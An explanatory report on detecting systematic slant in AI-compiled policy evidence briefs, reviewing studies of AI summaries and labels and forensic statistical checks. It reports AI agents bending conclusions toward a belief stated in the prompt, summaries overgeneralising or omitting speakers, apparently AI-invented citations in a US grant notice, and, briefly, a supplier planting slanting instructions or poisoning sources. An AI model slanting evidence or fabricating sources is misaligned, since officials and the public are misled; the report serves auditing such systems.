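# Detecting systematic slant in AI-compiled statistics and evidence summaries

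## What slant is and where it enters an AI-compiled brief

Governments and other institutions increasingly use AI systems to gather evidence for their decisions. An official types in a question, and the system searches databases, picks out studies, pulls figures from them, combines the figures and writes up the result. The compiling system is the AI model together with its prompts, tools and sources. The brief is the finished table of statistics, written summary or both that a decision maker reads. Slant is error or selection that consistently favours one answer to a question someone must decide, whether or not anyone intended it. A brief can be slanted even when each item in it passes a check.

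Outsiders know little about how officials use such systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* is a preliminary study of Germany, Switzerland and the UK by a digital-rights group. It describes officials researching topics and summarising documents with general chatbots and with in-house tools such as Switzerland's GovGPT. The tools change quickly. Britain's Redbox had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down. Outsiders mostly don't know what officials ask chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, but his ministry said in response to a freedom of information request that he had used none in his capacity as minister.

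Policy Atlas, built by the British innovation foundation Nesta, comes closer to a full compiling system. Nesta estimates that a rigorous evidence review takes up to 1,000 hours of work, which explains the tool's appeal. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports pilots with 40 users at the UK's Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office. They mostly valued the tool for getting oriented quickly and seeing what other countries had tried. One research officer said that it saved a great deal of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Users therefore still judge the evidence themselves, but they work from material that the system has chosen.

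More AI-compiled briefs are coming. UKRI's *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence* announces £11.5 million of British public money for AI-driven evidence synthesis aimed at policymakers. Avis et al. (2026) tested AI tools on nineteen rapid evidence products and found the tools promising in the early stages of research but of limited use on complex questions.

### Slant, noise and the reference point

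Cochrane, which publishes a standard handbook for medical evidence reviews, distinguishes bias from imprecision. Bias would make many repeats of a study wrong on average, whereas imprecision alone would scatter them around the right answer. Slant is similar to bias, and noise, meaning error that falls in both directions and tends to cancel over many items, is similar to imprecision. Slant is broader than bias because it includes selection. A brief that reports ten true findings and omits ten equally good ones on the other side is slanted, even if every number in it is correct.

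To tell slant from noise an auditor has to keep the plus and minus signs. The signed error of an item is the brief's value minus the reference value. Over n items, with b for the brief's values and r for the reference values,

mean signed error = [(b₁ − r₁) + (b₂ − r₂) + … + (bₙ − rₙ)] / n

If a brief lists unemployment rates for four regions with errors of +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.3 percentage points, its mean signed error is zero. A second brief that is 0.3 points too high in all four regions has a mean signed error of +0.3. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.3 points, but only the second overstates unemployment in every region. If errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of n errors has standard deviation σ/√n, which is σ/10 for 100 items, whereas a constant slant stays the same size as items are added.

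The sign of each error also has to show which side of the question it favors. In a brief about the minimum wage, an overstated job loss and an understated pay rise have opposite arithmetic signs, but both make a higher minimum wage look worse, so the auditor must flip one of them before averaging.

Failure counts and accuracy rates don't show which direction the errors favour. The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, and the official who decides the claim reads the summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the department checked 203 of these summaries and 45 failed. That rate is alarming, but the count alone doesn't show whether the tool is noisy or slanted. It would be noisy if 22 of the failures had strengthened the claimant's case and 23 had weakened it, and slanted against claimants if 40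 had weakened it.

To say that a brief leans, an auditor must measure its signed error against a reference point. NIST's *Bias*, an entry in a lexicon for forensic science, defines bias as the difference between the mean of several measurements under identical conditions and a known true value. A toxicology laboratory can prepare a sample with a known concentration, but someone auditing a policy brief rarely has a known true value and must use a substitute, such as an official statistic or an expert review. Nesta, for example, checks Policy Atlas by using it to repeat systematic reviews from its own earlier projects. These substitutes can also be slanted, and people disagree about which one to use on contested questions.

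### Five stages of one brief

A ministry deciding whether to extend a heat pump grant might ask an AI system to compile evidence on how much such grants raise uptake.

The system begins with search and selection. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes the early version of Policy Atlas, in which a language model suggests narrower sub-questions and the user sets the period, countries and exclusion criteria. The tool then searches OpenAlex, an index of more than 250 million research publications, and Overton, which covers roughly 18 million government and think-tank documents, and a model screens the results for relevance. Suppose that most of the results on heat pumps were written by the agencies that ran the grants. Agencies have less reason to write up a failed scheme, so the failures drop out before anyone reads the results. The model's handling of sources may add to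 this slant. In one version of the tests in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 language models ranked both institutional sources above both personal ones when the sources conflicted. That may be a sensible rule in general, but it produces slant where institutions and individuals tend to report different things, as grant agencies and disappointed householders might.

The next step is cleaning the data, which includes removing duplicates, converting units and dealing with gaps. If the grant records have no final meter reading for any household that gave up halfway through installation, the routine step of deleting incomplete rows removes these failed installations from the data. The ministry can't count on the system to flag missing data. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), AI agents analysed international survey data that lacked some countries, and their logs contained no sign that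 the agents had noticed.

Labelling and extraction turn documents into categories and numbers. In Policy Atlas, a model reads each document's title and abstract and assigns it a type of evidence, from expert opinion at the bottom to systematic reviews at the top. The type sets a base score. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the best model was 76.7% accurate on 90 human-labelled samples, which means it got 21 wrong. For slant, the direction of those errors, too high or too low on the scale, matters more than the overall accuracy.

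Errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it can still produce slant later in the pipeline. Policy Atlas scores a group of similar interventions by taking the highest qualifying score among the documents and then applying caps, for example where the evidence comes from a single study. Taking the maximum favours upward errors. If each of ten documents has an independent 10% chance of an inflated label, the chance that at least one label is inflated is about 65%. The caps, and a threshold on the model's confidence in each label, should reduce this effect, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

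Categories can slant a brief, just as scores can. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents on AI through a scripted pipeline that sent each one to a GPT model. Leam (2026) recounts in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that the raw output had 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine by criteria they set themselves. In the researchers' view, whoever writes such criteria decides which themes exist. In the heat pump brief, merging "noisy units" and "long waits for installers" into "practical issues" would turn two objections into one.

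Once the data are ready, the system chooses an analysis. A specification is one complete set of choices about data, exclusions, variables, model and test. If uptake was rising anyway, comparing it before and after the grant will give a larger effect than comparing regions with and without the grant. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a short statement of belief in the prompt shifted AI agents' conclusions towards that belief, and that reviewers had trouble finding anything wrong with the final reports. This finding about prompts may already be out of date. *Inference after coding agents* reran the immigration part of the experiment on corrected data and concluded that this kind of steering may not persist as agents improve. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that a stated belief barely changed the agents' estimates.

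The last stage where slant can enter is wording. "Grants raised uptake in most studies" and "grants had small and uncertain effects" can both be fair descriptions of the same table. AlgorithmWatch asked a chatbot to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from that of a centre-right politician. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to the centre-left office favoured strong regulation, and the reply to the centre-right office favoured caution against sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence. A minister who received only one of these replies would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed. The emails differed in the worries they expressed as well as in the sender, so the test cannot show which difference changed the conclusion, and AlgorithmWatch found other cases where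 similar changes had no effect.

### Where slant comes from

The emails are an example of slant from a user's prompt. Slant can also come from training, if the model learned from text that represents one side of a debate better, or from the sources, as with the missing reports on failed grants. Someone may also introduce it deliberately. A supplier with a stake in heat pumps could add a line to the system's standing instructions, or a lobby could fill the databases with studies that favor its position.

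An auditor can seldom tell from the brief alone which of these causes produced a slant, and even controlled experiments cannot always separate them. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, summarises a preregistered study in which chat systems rated fixed arguments attributed to different sources. One model gave a national-security argument an average of 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to the campaign group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans, while a civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names. A flat preference for one group cannot explain that pattern. A mismatch between the argument and the position expected of the source might, but the study did not vary expected position separately from credibility, familiarity or expertise, so Loi leaves the mechanism open. An auditor can measure a lean without knowing its cause but must know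 the cause to fix it, since rewording the prompt will not correct a lopsided database.

### Why checking items one at a time fails

Suppose the heat pump brief combines 25 estimates of how many percentage points a grant adds to uptake, each with a standard error of 5 points. The usual method, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, set out, is a weighted average in which each estimate Yᵢ has a weight of one over its squared standard error:

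pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Because the standard errors are equal, the studies get equal weight and the pooled estimate is the plain mean. If the estimates are independent, the mean's standard error is 5/√25, or 1 point. Suppose the unslanted pooled estimate is 1.2 points. Dividing by the standard error gives z = 1.2, well below the customary 1.96, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.2. The fair summary is that the studies do not establish an effect.

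Raising every estimate by 1 point, or 0.2 of its standard error, also raises the mean of the 25 estimates by 1 point, which is a full pooled standard error. The pooled estimate becomes 2.2, z becomes 2.2, and the interval runs from about 0.2 to 4.2, so the brief now reports a statistically significant effect. Many papers report several versions of their main result, and a system that regularly extracts the slightly higher one would produce this shift without fabricating anything.

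A checker who examines items one at a time has almost no chance of catching a 1-point slant. If she repeats one of the studies at the same size, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A conventional 5% test would therefore flag the item about 5.2% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no slant. Checking the paper does not help much either, because the extracted number does appear in it. If the system's 1-point errors had instead gone up or down at random, the pooled estimate would typically have moved by only 0.2 points.

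In general, a shift of d standard errors in each of n equally precise estimates moves the pooled z by d√n, so the more estimates there are, the smaller the slant that can flip a conclusion. Real differences between the studies reduce this effect. If the true effects vary across studies as much as the sampling error does, the pooled standard error grows to about 1.4 points, and the same shift is only about 0.7 pooled standard errors.

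There are six main views on how an auditor could notice a shift like this. One is that the finished numbers contain statistical traces of it, such as too many results just past the threshold for significance. Another is that only remeasuring a random sample of the items can show the size and direction of the error. Others would rerun the analysis with other reasonable specifications to see where the reported result falls among the results. Comparing several AI models on the same items takes less effort, and works to the extent that the models don't share errors. An opponent, human or machine, can argue against the brief and look for evidence it left out. Finally, an auditor who can operate the compiling system can feed it inputs for which she already knows the right answers.

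## Slant already measured in AI summaries and AI-made data

Several research teams have compared AI-written summaries and AI-assigned labels with the original texts or with human work. Most report how often the output is wrong, which, like the Home Office's count of failed summaries, doesn't show the direction of the errors. Some of the studies include enough detail to work it out.

### Claims broader than their sources

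Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 covered 200 research abstracts, half of them medical, and 600 covered 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim. It can turn a finding about particular people into a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained one of these broad conclusions and the original did not.

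The researchers' main result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. These are net figures, calculated by subtracting the number of originals with broad conclusions from the number of summaries with them. The researchers also counted summaries that narrowed the conclusion. When they simply asked for summaries of 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusion in 48 cases and narrowed it in 3, while LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed 2, differences too lopsided to be noise.

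Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude for science summaries because their regression found no significant difference between any Claude model's summaries and the originals. The raw counts are less reassuring, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed 2. If the two errors were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Under the plain prompt, only the old Claude 2 made errors that look like noise, broadening 10 conclusions and narrowing 13 in 200 summaries.

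Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%. Users of ordinary chat interfaces often can't see or change that setting.

One can object that a summary has to leave things out and that dropping a qualifier is often good writing. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be warranted and useful, but they compared summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the evidence would have supported more. Some of the cases they count look harmless, such as DeepSeek's change from "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer. Among the serious cases, LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug dulaglutide as effective and safe for young people with type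 2 diabetes. According to the original, either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. A single rate that combines harmless and serious cases probably overstates the harm.

Shortening alone doesn't explain the lean, though. Experts had also summarised the 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Specialists writing for other specialists are a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have done worse.

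Overgeneralising makes any finding sound more widely true, including a finding of no effect, so it doesn't by itself favour one side of a policy question. ChatGPT-3.5, for example, turned one trial's failure to find more irregular heartbeats among coffee drinkers into a general claim about coffee. Overgeneralising creates a slant when most of the sources favour the same side. If most studies of heat pump grants are favourable, and results like "the grant raised uptake in two towns" repeatedly become "grants raise uptake", the brief will overstate the evidence for grants. The older models did not tend to add recommendations. Among 800 of their summaries written with the plain prompt, 19 turned a description into a recommendation and 30 did the reverse.

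Most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The researchers ran their last tests in March 2025, and developers have since replaced these models several times. The percentages are therefore a reason to test a current compiling system, but they don't estimate how it behaves.

### Changes of tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, which is dated, and three small models (Phi-3-mini and two Llama models). GPT-4o-mini classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's class differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

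That figure combines all types of change, but the paper also reports each type separately, so readers can add up the shifts in each direction. The table shows some of the results alongside those of Peters and Chin-Yee, as percentages of summaries.

| Study | Model and texts | Errors one way | Errors the other way | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | LLaMA 3.3 70B, medical abstracts | 71 broader | 2 narrower | 69 broader |
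| Peters and Chin-Yee | ChatGPT-4o, medical abstracts | 48 broader | 3 narrower | 45 broader |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Claude 2, all abstracts | 5 broader | 6.5 narrower | 1.5 narrower |
| Alessa and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, news | 14.2 more positive | 10.6 more negative | 3.6 more positive |
| Alessa and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, reviews | 7.9 more positive | 8.1 more negative | 0.2 more negative |
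| Alessa and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, reviews | 10.7 more positive | 23.8 more negative | 13.1 more negative |

GPT-3.5-turbo changed the tone of 16% of the reviews, with almost no net shift toward positive or negative. Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down praise in product reviews, since the most common change was from positive to neutral. For three of the four models, shifts toward a more positive tone nearly cancel this out. Only Phi-3-mini clearly made the reviews sound worse. Some of the changes may also come from GPT-4o-mini, which classified the tone, rather than from the summaries, because a classifier that labels borderline text inconsistently will report a change where there was none.

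A net lean near zero can also hide a consistent error. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), an early study of company disclosures, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries exaggerated a document's tone, whether positive or negative. If half the documents are positive and half are negative, the signed errors could average about zero even though every summary exaggerates. An auditor would notice this only if she averaged the errors separately for positive and negative documents.

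### What summaries leave out

Alessa and colleagues also found that some summaries drew too heavily on the opening of a text. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the first third of the source more than the middle third by a set margin. This could slant summaries of documents that tend to put one side first, such as committee reports that print the majority's view before the dissent.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied omission more directly in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 2,000 summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The debates contained 1,242 speeches by members of seven party groups.

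The usual automatic scores for summaries are nearly useless for this purpose, as the researchers show with a toy debate. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, rated an accurate paraphrase (0.62) below a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions (0.72) and one that left Ringo out (0.71).

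So the researchers had a separate model, Qwen3, reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the reconstruction with the speech. Content missing from the reconstruction suggests omission, while content the speech doesn't support suggests misrepresentation. Three human annotators checked Qwen3's extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

Most models covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully, after the researchers adjusted for when each person spoke. This was mainly because the summaries left out more of what other speakers had said; they did not generally attribute false statements to them. A test that asks a chatbot for its political opinions could easily miss this political slant. The scoring rule somewhat favours the finding that the gap came from omission, because the researchers recorded no misrepresentation for a speaker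 whom a summary left out altogether. The groups that the models omitted most would therefore tend to look the most accurately represented.

Frequent error can also hide slant. When Microsoft's small Phi-4 model summarised a whole debate in one go, it left out so many speakers from the middle of the debate that no party difference was measurable. When the researchers had it summarise each speech separately and then combine the results, the summaries covered those speakers again, and a lean towards the left-of-centre parties became visible. Instructing the model to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on how much it left out the middle speakers.

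Cunningham and colleagues assume that every speaker deserves equally full coverage. A clerk writing minutes would probably agree, but a policy analyst might say that some speeches had more substance than others.

AI summaries of medical evidence may leave out whom a study was about. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 44 systematic reviews covering about 1,200 studies of children, adults or older adults. For each review, GPT-4.1 Nano, Qwen2.5 and Longformer each wrote a summary from the abstracts of the included studies. The researchers then checked which age details from the published review each summary kept and which it added without support. Summaries about adults kept the fewest age details. The paper is inconsistent about the unsupported additions. Its abstract says that underrepresented groups were more prone to them, but its introduction says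 that they were most common for adults.

The errors in this study differ between age groups, but whether they slant the answer depends on the decision being made. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a drug suits people over 70, and most of the trials enrolled people in their forties. A summary that omits the ages makes the evidence look more relevant than it is. The omission would do little harm if the ministry were deciding about people in their forties.

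Finance researchers have begun to measure omissions and additions separately. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, the July 2026 revision of "LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error" by Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal examines what four models left out and what they added when summarising risk disclosures and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. An auditor can find additions by checking the summary's claims against the source, but to find omissions she has to start from the source and check what is missing from the summary.

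### Labels that become statistics

When a model labels thousands of texts and someone counts the labels, the labelling errors turn into an error in a statistic. Let p be the true share of texts in a category, such as offensive posts. The false alarm rate is the share of other texts that the model wrongly puts in the category, and the miss rate is the share of texts in the category that it fails to put there. Then

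reported share − true share = (1 − p) × false alarm rate − p × miss rate

*Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* traces directional bias to this imbalance between false positives and false negatives. The bias can occur even when the two error rates are equal. If 5% of posts are offensive and both error rates are 10%, the reported share is 14%, because harmless posts far outnumber offensive ones and so produce more misclassifications.

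*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) measured these rates for three open 7-billion-parameter models on six tweet-labelling tasks, with four kinds of prompt. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. If 30% of tweets were offensive, Zephyr would label about 10% as offensive. Mistral erred the other way, labelling 60.4% of the tweets without hate speech as hate speech. Qwen also applied harmful labels too often. A ministry that used one of these models to measure online abuse would get a badly slanted figure, either too low or too high depending on the model.

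With a neutral prompt, all three models understated the share of tweets opposed to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points and put too many tweets in the neutral class. An auditor who compared Zephyr with Mistral would quickly see a problem with the harm labels, but she might trust the abortion labels because the models agree. None of the four kinds of prompt fixed the errors in all three models, and a prompt that stressed safety sometimes made the abortion figures worse. These are small models, and much larger ones may do better.

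Random errors in labels can also distort estimated relationships. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that random error in a measured variable weakens its estimated link with an outcome. In the simplest case, if the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the true values, the estimated effect shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its real size. A ministry that uses noisy labels to record which households received advice would therefore tend to underestimate the effect of the advice. Errors that are correlated with other features of the data are less predictable, and can bias the estimate in either direction or even reverse its sign.

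### Invented citations and lopsided ones

Journalists and courts have caught governments making a much cruder error than slant, which is citing studies that don't exist. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collected five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents. A US case followed that summer. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the grant conditions for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program to require grantees to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Local governments and other organisations sued.

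On 19 August a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, partly granted their request for a preliminary injunction. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) temporarily barred HHS from implementing the policy, to the extent that his accompanying opinion allows. In a passage of that opinion quoted in Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), Cooper wrote that the funding notices cite public health studies that appear not to exist or not to support the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026), a report by the news service HealthDay, describes the ruling in similar terms. Cooper's wording does not amount to a finding that HHS staff used AI.

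The case involved more than the citations. Education Week (2026) quotes Cooper as saying that the department may not impose conditions that Congress did not intend or that are unreasonable or unexplained. The department's lawyers had argued that the lawsuit was premature.

One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had checked the seven footnotes on body literacy. According to Crosscheck, two of the articles did not exist. Three others were attributed to real authors, but the cited journals had never published the articles. The lawyer found similar articles by those authors elsewhere, and they did not support the department's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, and HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions. Nobody challenged the other two footnotes.

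Anyone can detect an invented citation in minutes by searching for the paper. The search doesn't depend on the person's views on sex education, and a single nonexistent paper is enough to embarrass a ministry. Checking whether a real paper supports a claim takes longer because someone has to read it. But both checks examine only the studies a document cites, so a lopsided selection of real, correctly described studies passes both.

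To detect a lopsided set of citations, an auditor has to know what the brief could have cited. Suppose a brief on heat pump grants cites ten real studies, eight favourable and two unfavourable, from a literature of 40 studies of equal quality. If 30 of the 40 are favourable, the brief reflects the literature about as closely as ten citations can. If only 20 are favourable, the brief looks slanted, but ten studies drawn at random would include eight or more favourable ones about 3.2% of the time, and eight or more on either side about 6.5% of the time. So even an auditor who knew the entire literature could not reject chance at the usual 5% level without a prior reason to suspect slant in one particular direction.

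In practice she would also have to decide which studies belong in the pool, and a defender of the brief could justify each omission by citing relevance or quality. A compiling system that looked up every reference before printing it would not have cited the two nonexistent papers in the HHS notices, but it could still produce the list of eight and two.

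## The view that the finished numbers give slant away

An auditor who has only the brief, without its source files or access to the system that compiled it, can still do arithmetic on the figures. Forensic statistics provides methods for this. Heathers, who helped invent several of the tests, wrote a free textbook about them (2025). According to Motulsky, in *Book Review*, its core idea is that scientific papers contain statistical patterns that show whether the numbers add up.

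The tests need only published numbers, and free software runs many of them. On the web page *guess I'll have to do more of these*, Heathers calls the techniques very easy to understand and use, as long as people deploy them correctly. The tests also don't require cooperation from anyone under suspicion. In *Detecting Corruption*, Ensminger and Leder-Luis make this point about development aid, where academics or donor governments could test spending reports without help from the officials who wrote them. The methods are also becoming routine. According to Jung, Hussey and Elson, in *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, Cochrane will soon require a set of forensic checks called INSPECT-SR in all systematic health reviews.

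However, Heathers claims less for forensic analysis than this view requires. Polytechnique Insights quotes him as saying that it evaluates the consistency of research and is not designed to "find fraud". Slant is even harder to find than fraud. The tests can show that a number is impossible, that someone probably invented a set of numbers, or that a set of results has a suspicious pattern of selection. Only the tests for selection have much chance of detecting slant in a brief made of true numbers.

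### Impossible numbers

Nick Brown and Heathers introduced the best-known test for impossible numbers, GRIM, which stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose a brief reports that 20 householders rated their heat pumps in whole numbers from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.47. The 20 ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings has a mean of 3.47.

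For a mean M with two decimals and N answers, the auditor looks for a whole-number total in the range

(M − 0.005) × N ≤ total < (M + 0.005) × N

In the example, the range runs from 69.3 to 69.5 and contains no whole number. With 100 answers it would run from 346.5 to 347.5, which contains 347, so the same mean would pass. The range is N/100 wide, so a randomly mistyped mean has about an 80% chance of failing when there are 20 answers, a 20% chance when there are 80, and almost none when there are more than 100, as in most surveys that matter to a ministry.

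GRIM has worked well in psychology, where samples are often small. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71, of which 36 had at least one impossible mean. Brown and two colleagues later applied it to papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about how the price of a pizza buffet affects how much people eat. Many of the published means were impossible, and the raw data later showed that the papers had misstated many of the sample sizes and miscalculated many of the values.

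The test also produces false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists the conditions under which a failure is meaningful: people gave whole-number answers, the figure is their plain average, and the auditor knows the sample size, the number of decimals and the rounding rule. In one case, a critic reported several impossible means in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. The experimenters replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings, so the correct divisor was two or three times the number of people. With that divisor, some of the "impossible" means were possible.

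The same commentary describes a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, that reported mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. Both means fail GRIM, and the journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values. But the GRIM failures alone would have been weak grounds for suspicion, because software that cuts off the third decimal instead of rounding would print 227/40 (5.675) and 231/40 (5.775) as exactly these two means.

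Another program, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the reported test statistics and degrees of freedom. A psychology paper might report "t(28) = 2.00, p = .03", but a t of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .055, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level as the paper reported. The program's developers ran it on more than 30,000 psychology papers and found at least one inconsistent p-value in half of them.

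Statcheck reads only results in American Psychological Association format, and it skips tables, where a policy brief would put most of its numbers. Thomas Schmidt, a critic of the program, reanalysed the developers' validation data and found that only about 60% of its flags were correct and that it caught only about 52% of the real inconsistencies. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes an attempt to use statcheck and GRIM on the studies that go into meta-analyses. Removing the flawed studies could shift the results, but the researchers ran into practical limits when they tried to do this at scale.

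Statcheck is more useful than GRIM for detecting slant in one respect, because it shows the direction of each discrepancy. GRIM can show that a mean of 3.47 is impossible, but the correct value could be 3.45 or 3.50, so the auditor can't tell whether the error raised or lowered it. Statcheck recalculates the p-value, so the auditor can see whether the reported one is too small or too large. Suppose a brief had twelve inconsistent p-values and eleven were too small. If errors were equally likely in either direction, eleven or more would be too small only about 0.3% of the time, so this would be good evidence that the brief overstates significance.

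However, accurate numbers always pass these checks. A mean that somebody measured is a possible mean, and a correctly calculated p-value matches its test statistic. GRIM and statcheck would not flag the lopsided list of eight favourable studies and two unfavourable ones, as long as the system copied the figures correctly. Nor would they flag a brief that took the higher of two published estimates every time.

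### Invented numbers

A number can be possible and still be made up. To look for invention, auditors usually test many numbers together, and the classic tool is Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many natural datasets. The law gives the share of numbers that begin with digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of numbers should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. Ensminger and Leder-Luis explain the intuition with a growing quantity, which has to double for its first digit to go from 1 to 2 but grow by only about 12% to go from 8 to 9, so it spends longer at the low digits. For each first digit, the auditor counts the figures that begin with it, subtracts the expected count, squares the difference and divides by the expected count, then adds up the nine results. A total above about 15.5 is significant at the 5% level.

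For the law to hold, the numbers should spread over several orders of magnitude, without a narrow natural range, and come from a mixture of sources or from repeated multiplication, as when a bill multiplies prices by quantities. If most heat pump installations cost between £8,000 and £15,000, most of the prices will begin with 8, 9 or 1, whether or not anyone made them up. Percentages and survey means, which fill a typical policy brief, usually don't follow the law for the same reason.

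The usual tests also require enough numbers. In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Cano-Rodríguez (2025) calculated what share of a dataset's numbers would need evenly spread first digits before these tests could be expected to reach significance. The share is about 38% for a dataset of 100 numbers and 25% for one of nearly 250. For a million numbers, it is less than 0.5%, so a very large and perfectly usable dataset may fail because of a trivial quirk.

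#### Greece and Kenya

Greek public finances are the standard case from official statistics. In October 2009 the new government raised its forecast of that year's deficit from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP. The following January, the European Commission condemned "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities", according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010). Bernhard Rauch, Max Göttsche, Gernot Brähler and Stefan Engel later ran Benford tests on the deficit-related figures that EU governments had sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. They found that Greece's figures deviated most among the euro states, as reported in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*. Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, answers "Perhaps so" to the question of whether the test could have caught the problem in time.

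That seems about right, but the test came after the scandal, when everyone already knew which country to look at, and some country always has the largest deviation. Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2014), in *Deficit versus social statistics*, tried to strengthen the case by comparing deficit figures with social security figures, which governments have less reason to falsify. The deficit figures fitted Benford's law worse in all but one of the 27 EU member states, and the researchers concluded that governments widely misreport deficits. But when nearly every government shows the same pattern, it is at least as easy to explain it by supposing that deficit data simply fit the law less well than social security data.

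The digits also don't show what the error was. Eurostat describes transfers from the Greek state budget to a public body called DEKA. DEKA counted them as revenue in 2003 and 2004, but the working balance of the state budget left them out, which made the deficit look smaller. An auditor can find that kind of error by comparing the two sets of accounts, even though the digits of the remaining numbers may look normal.

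Ensminger and Leder-Luis tried to use digit tests to show which way numbers had been pushed. They studied over 4,300 reported expenses, ranging from 1,508 to 9 million shillings, from a World Bank project in the dry regions of Kenya. After setting aside 0 and 5, which are common in honest rounding, they found too many 2s and 8s and too few 1s and 9s, the same preferences that appear when people guess their ages for African censuses. They also found that high digits were especially common where they were worth the most money. Digits in the ten-thousands place were too high overall and in 8 of the 11 districts, and high digits became scarcer in the less valuable places. They suggest that officials had padded the expensive digits and used low ones elsewhere to make the tables look normal.

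The World Bank's investigators checked the supporting documents for 28,000 transactions and flagged 66% as suspected fraud or questionable. Districts that failed more digit tests also had more flagged transactions. The digit tests are therefore better validated here than in the Greek case, although the investigators had visited only five of the districts in the digit study. One of the researchers had to negotiate for two years to get the project reports, and the Bank released only about two thirds of them.

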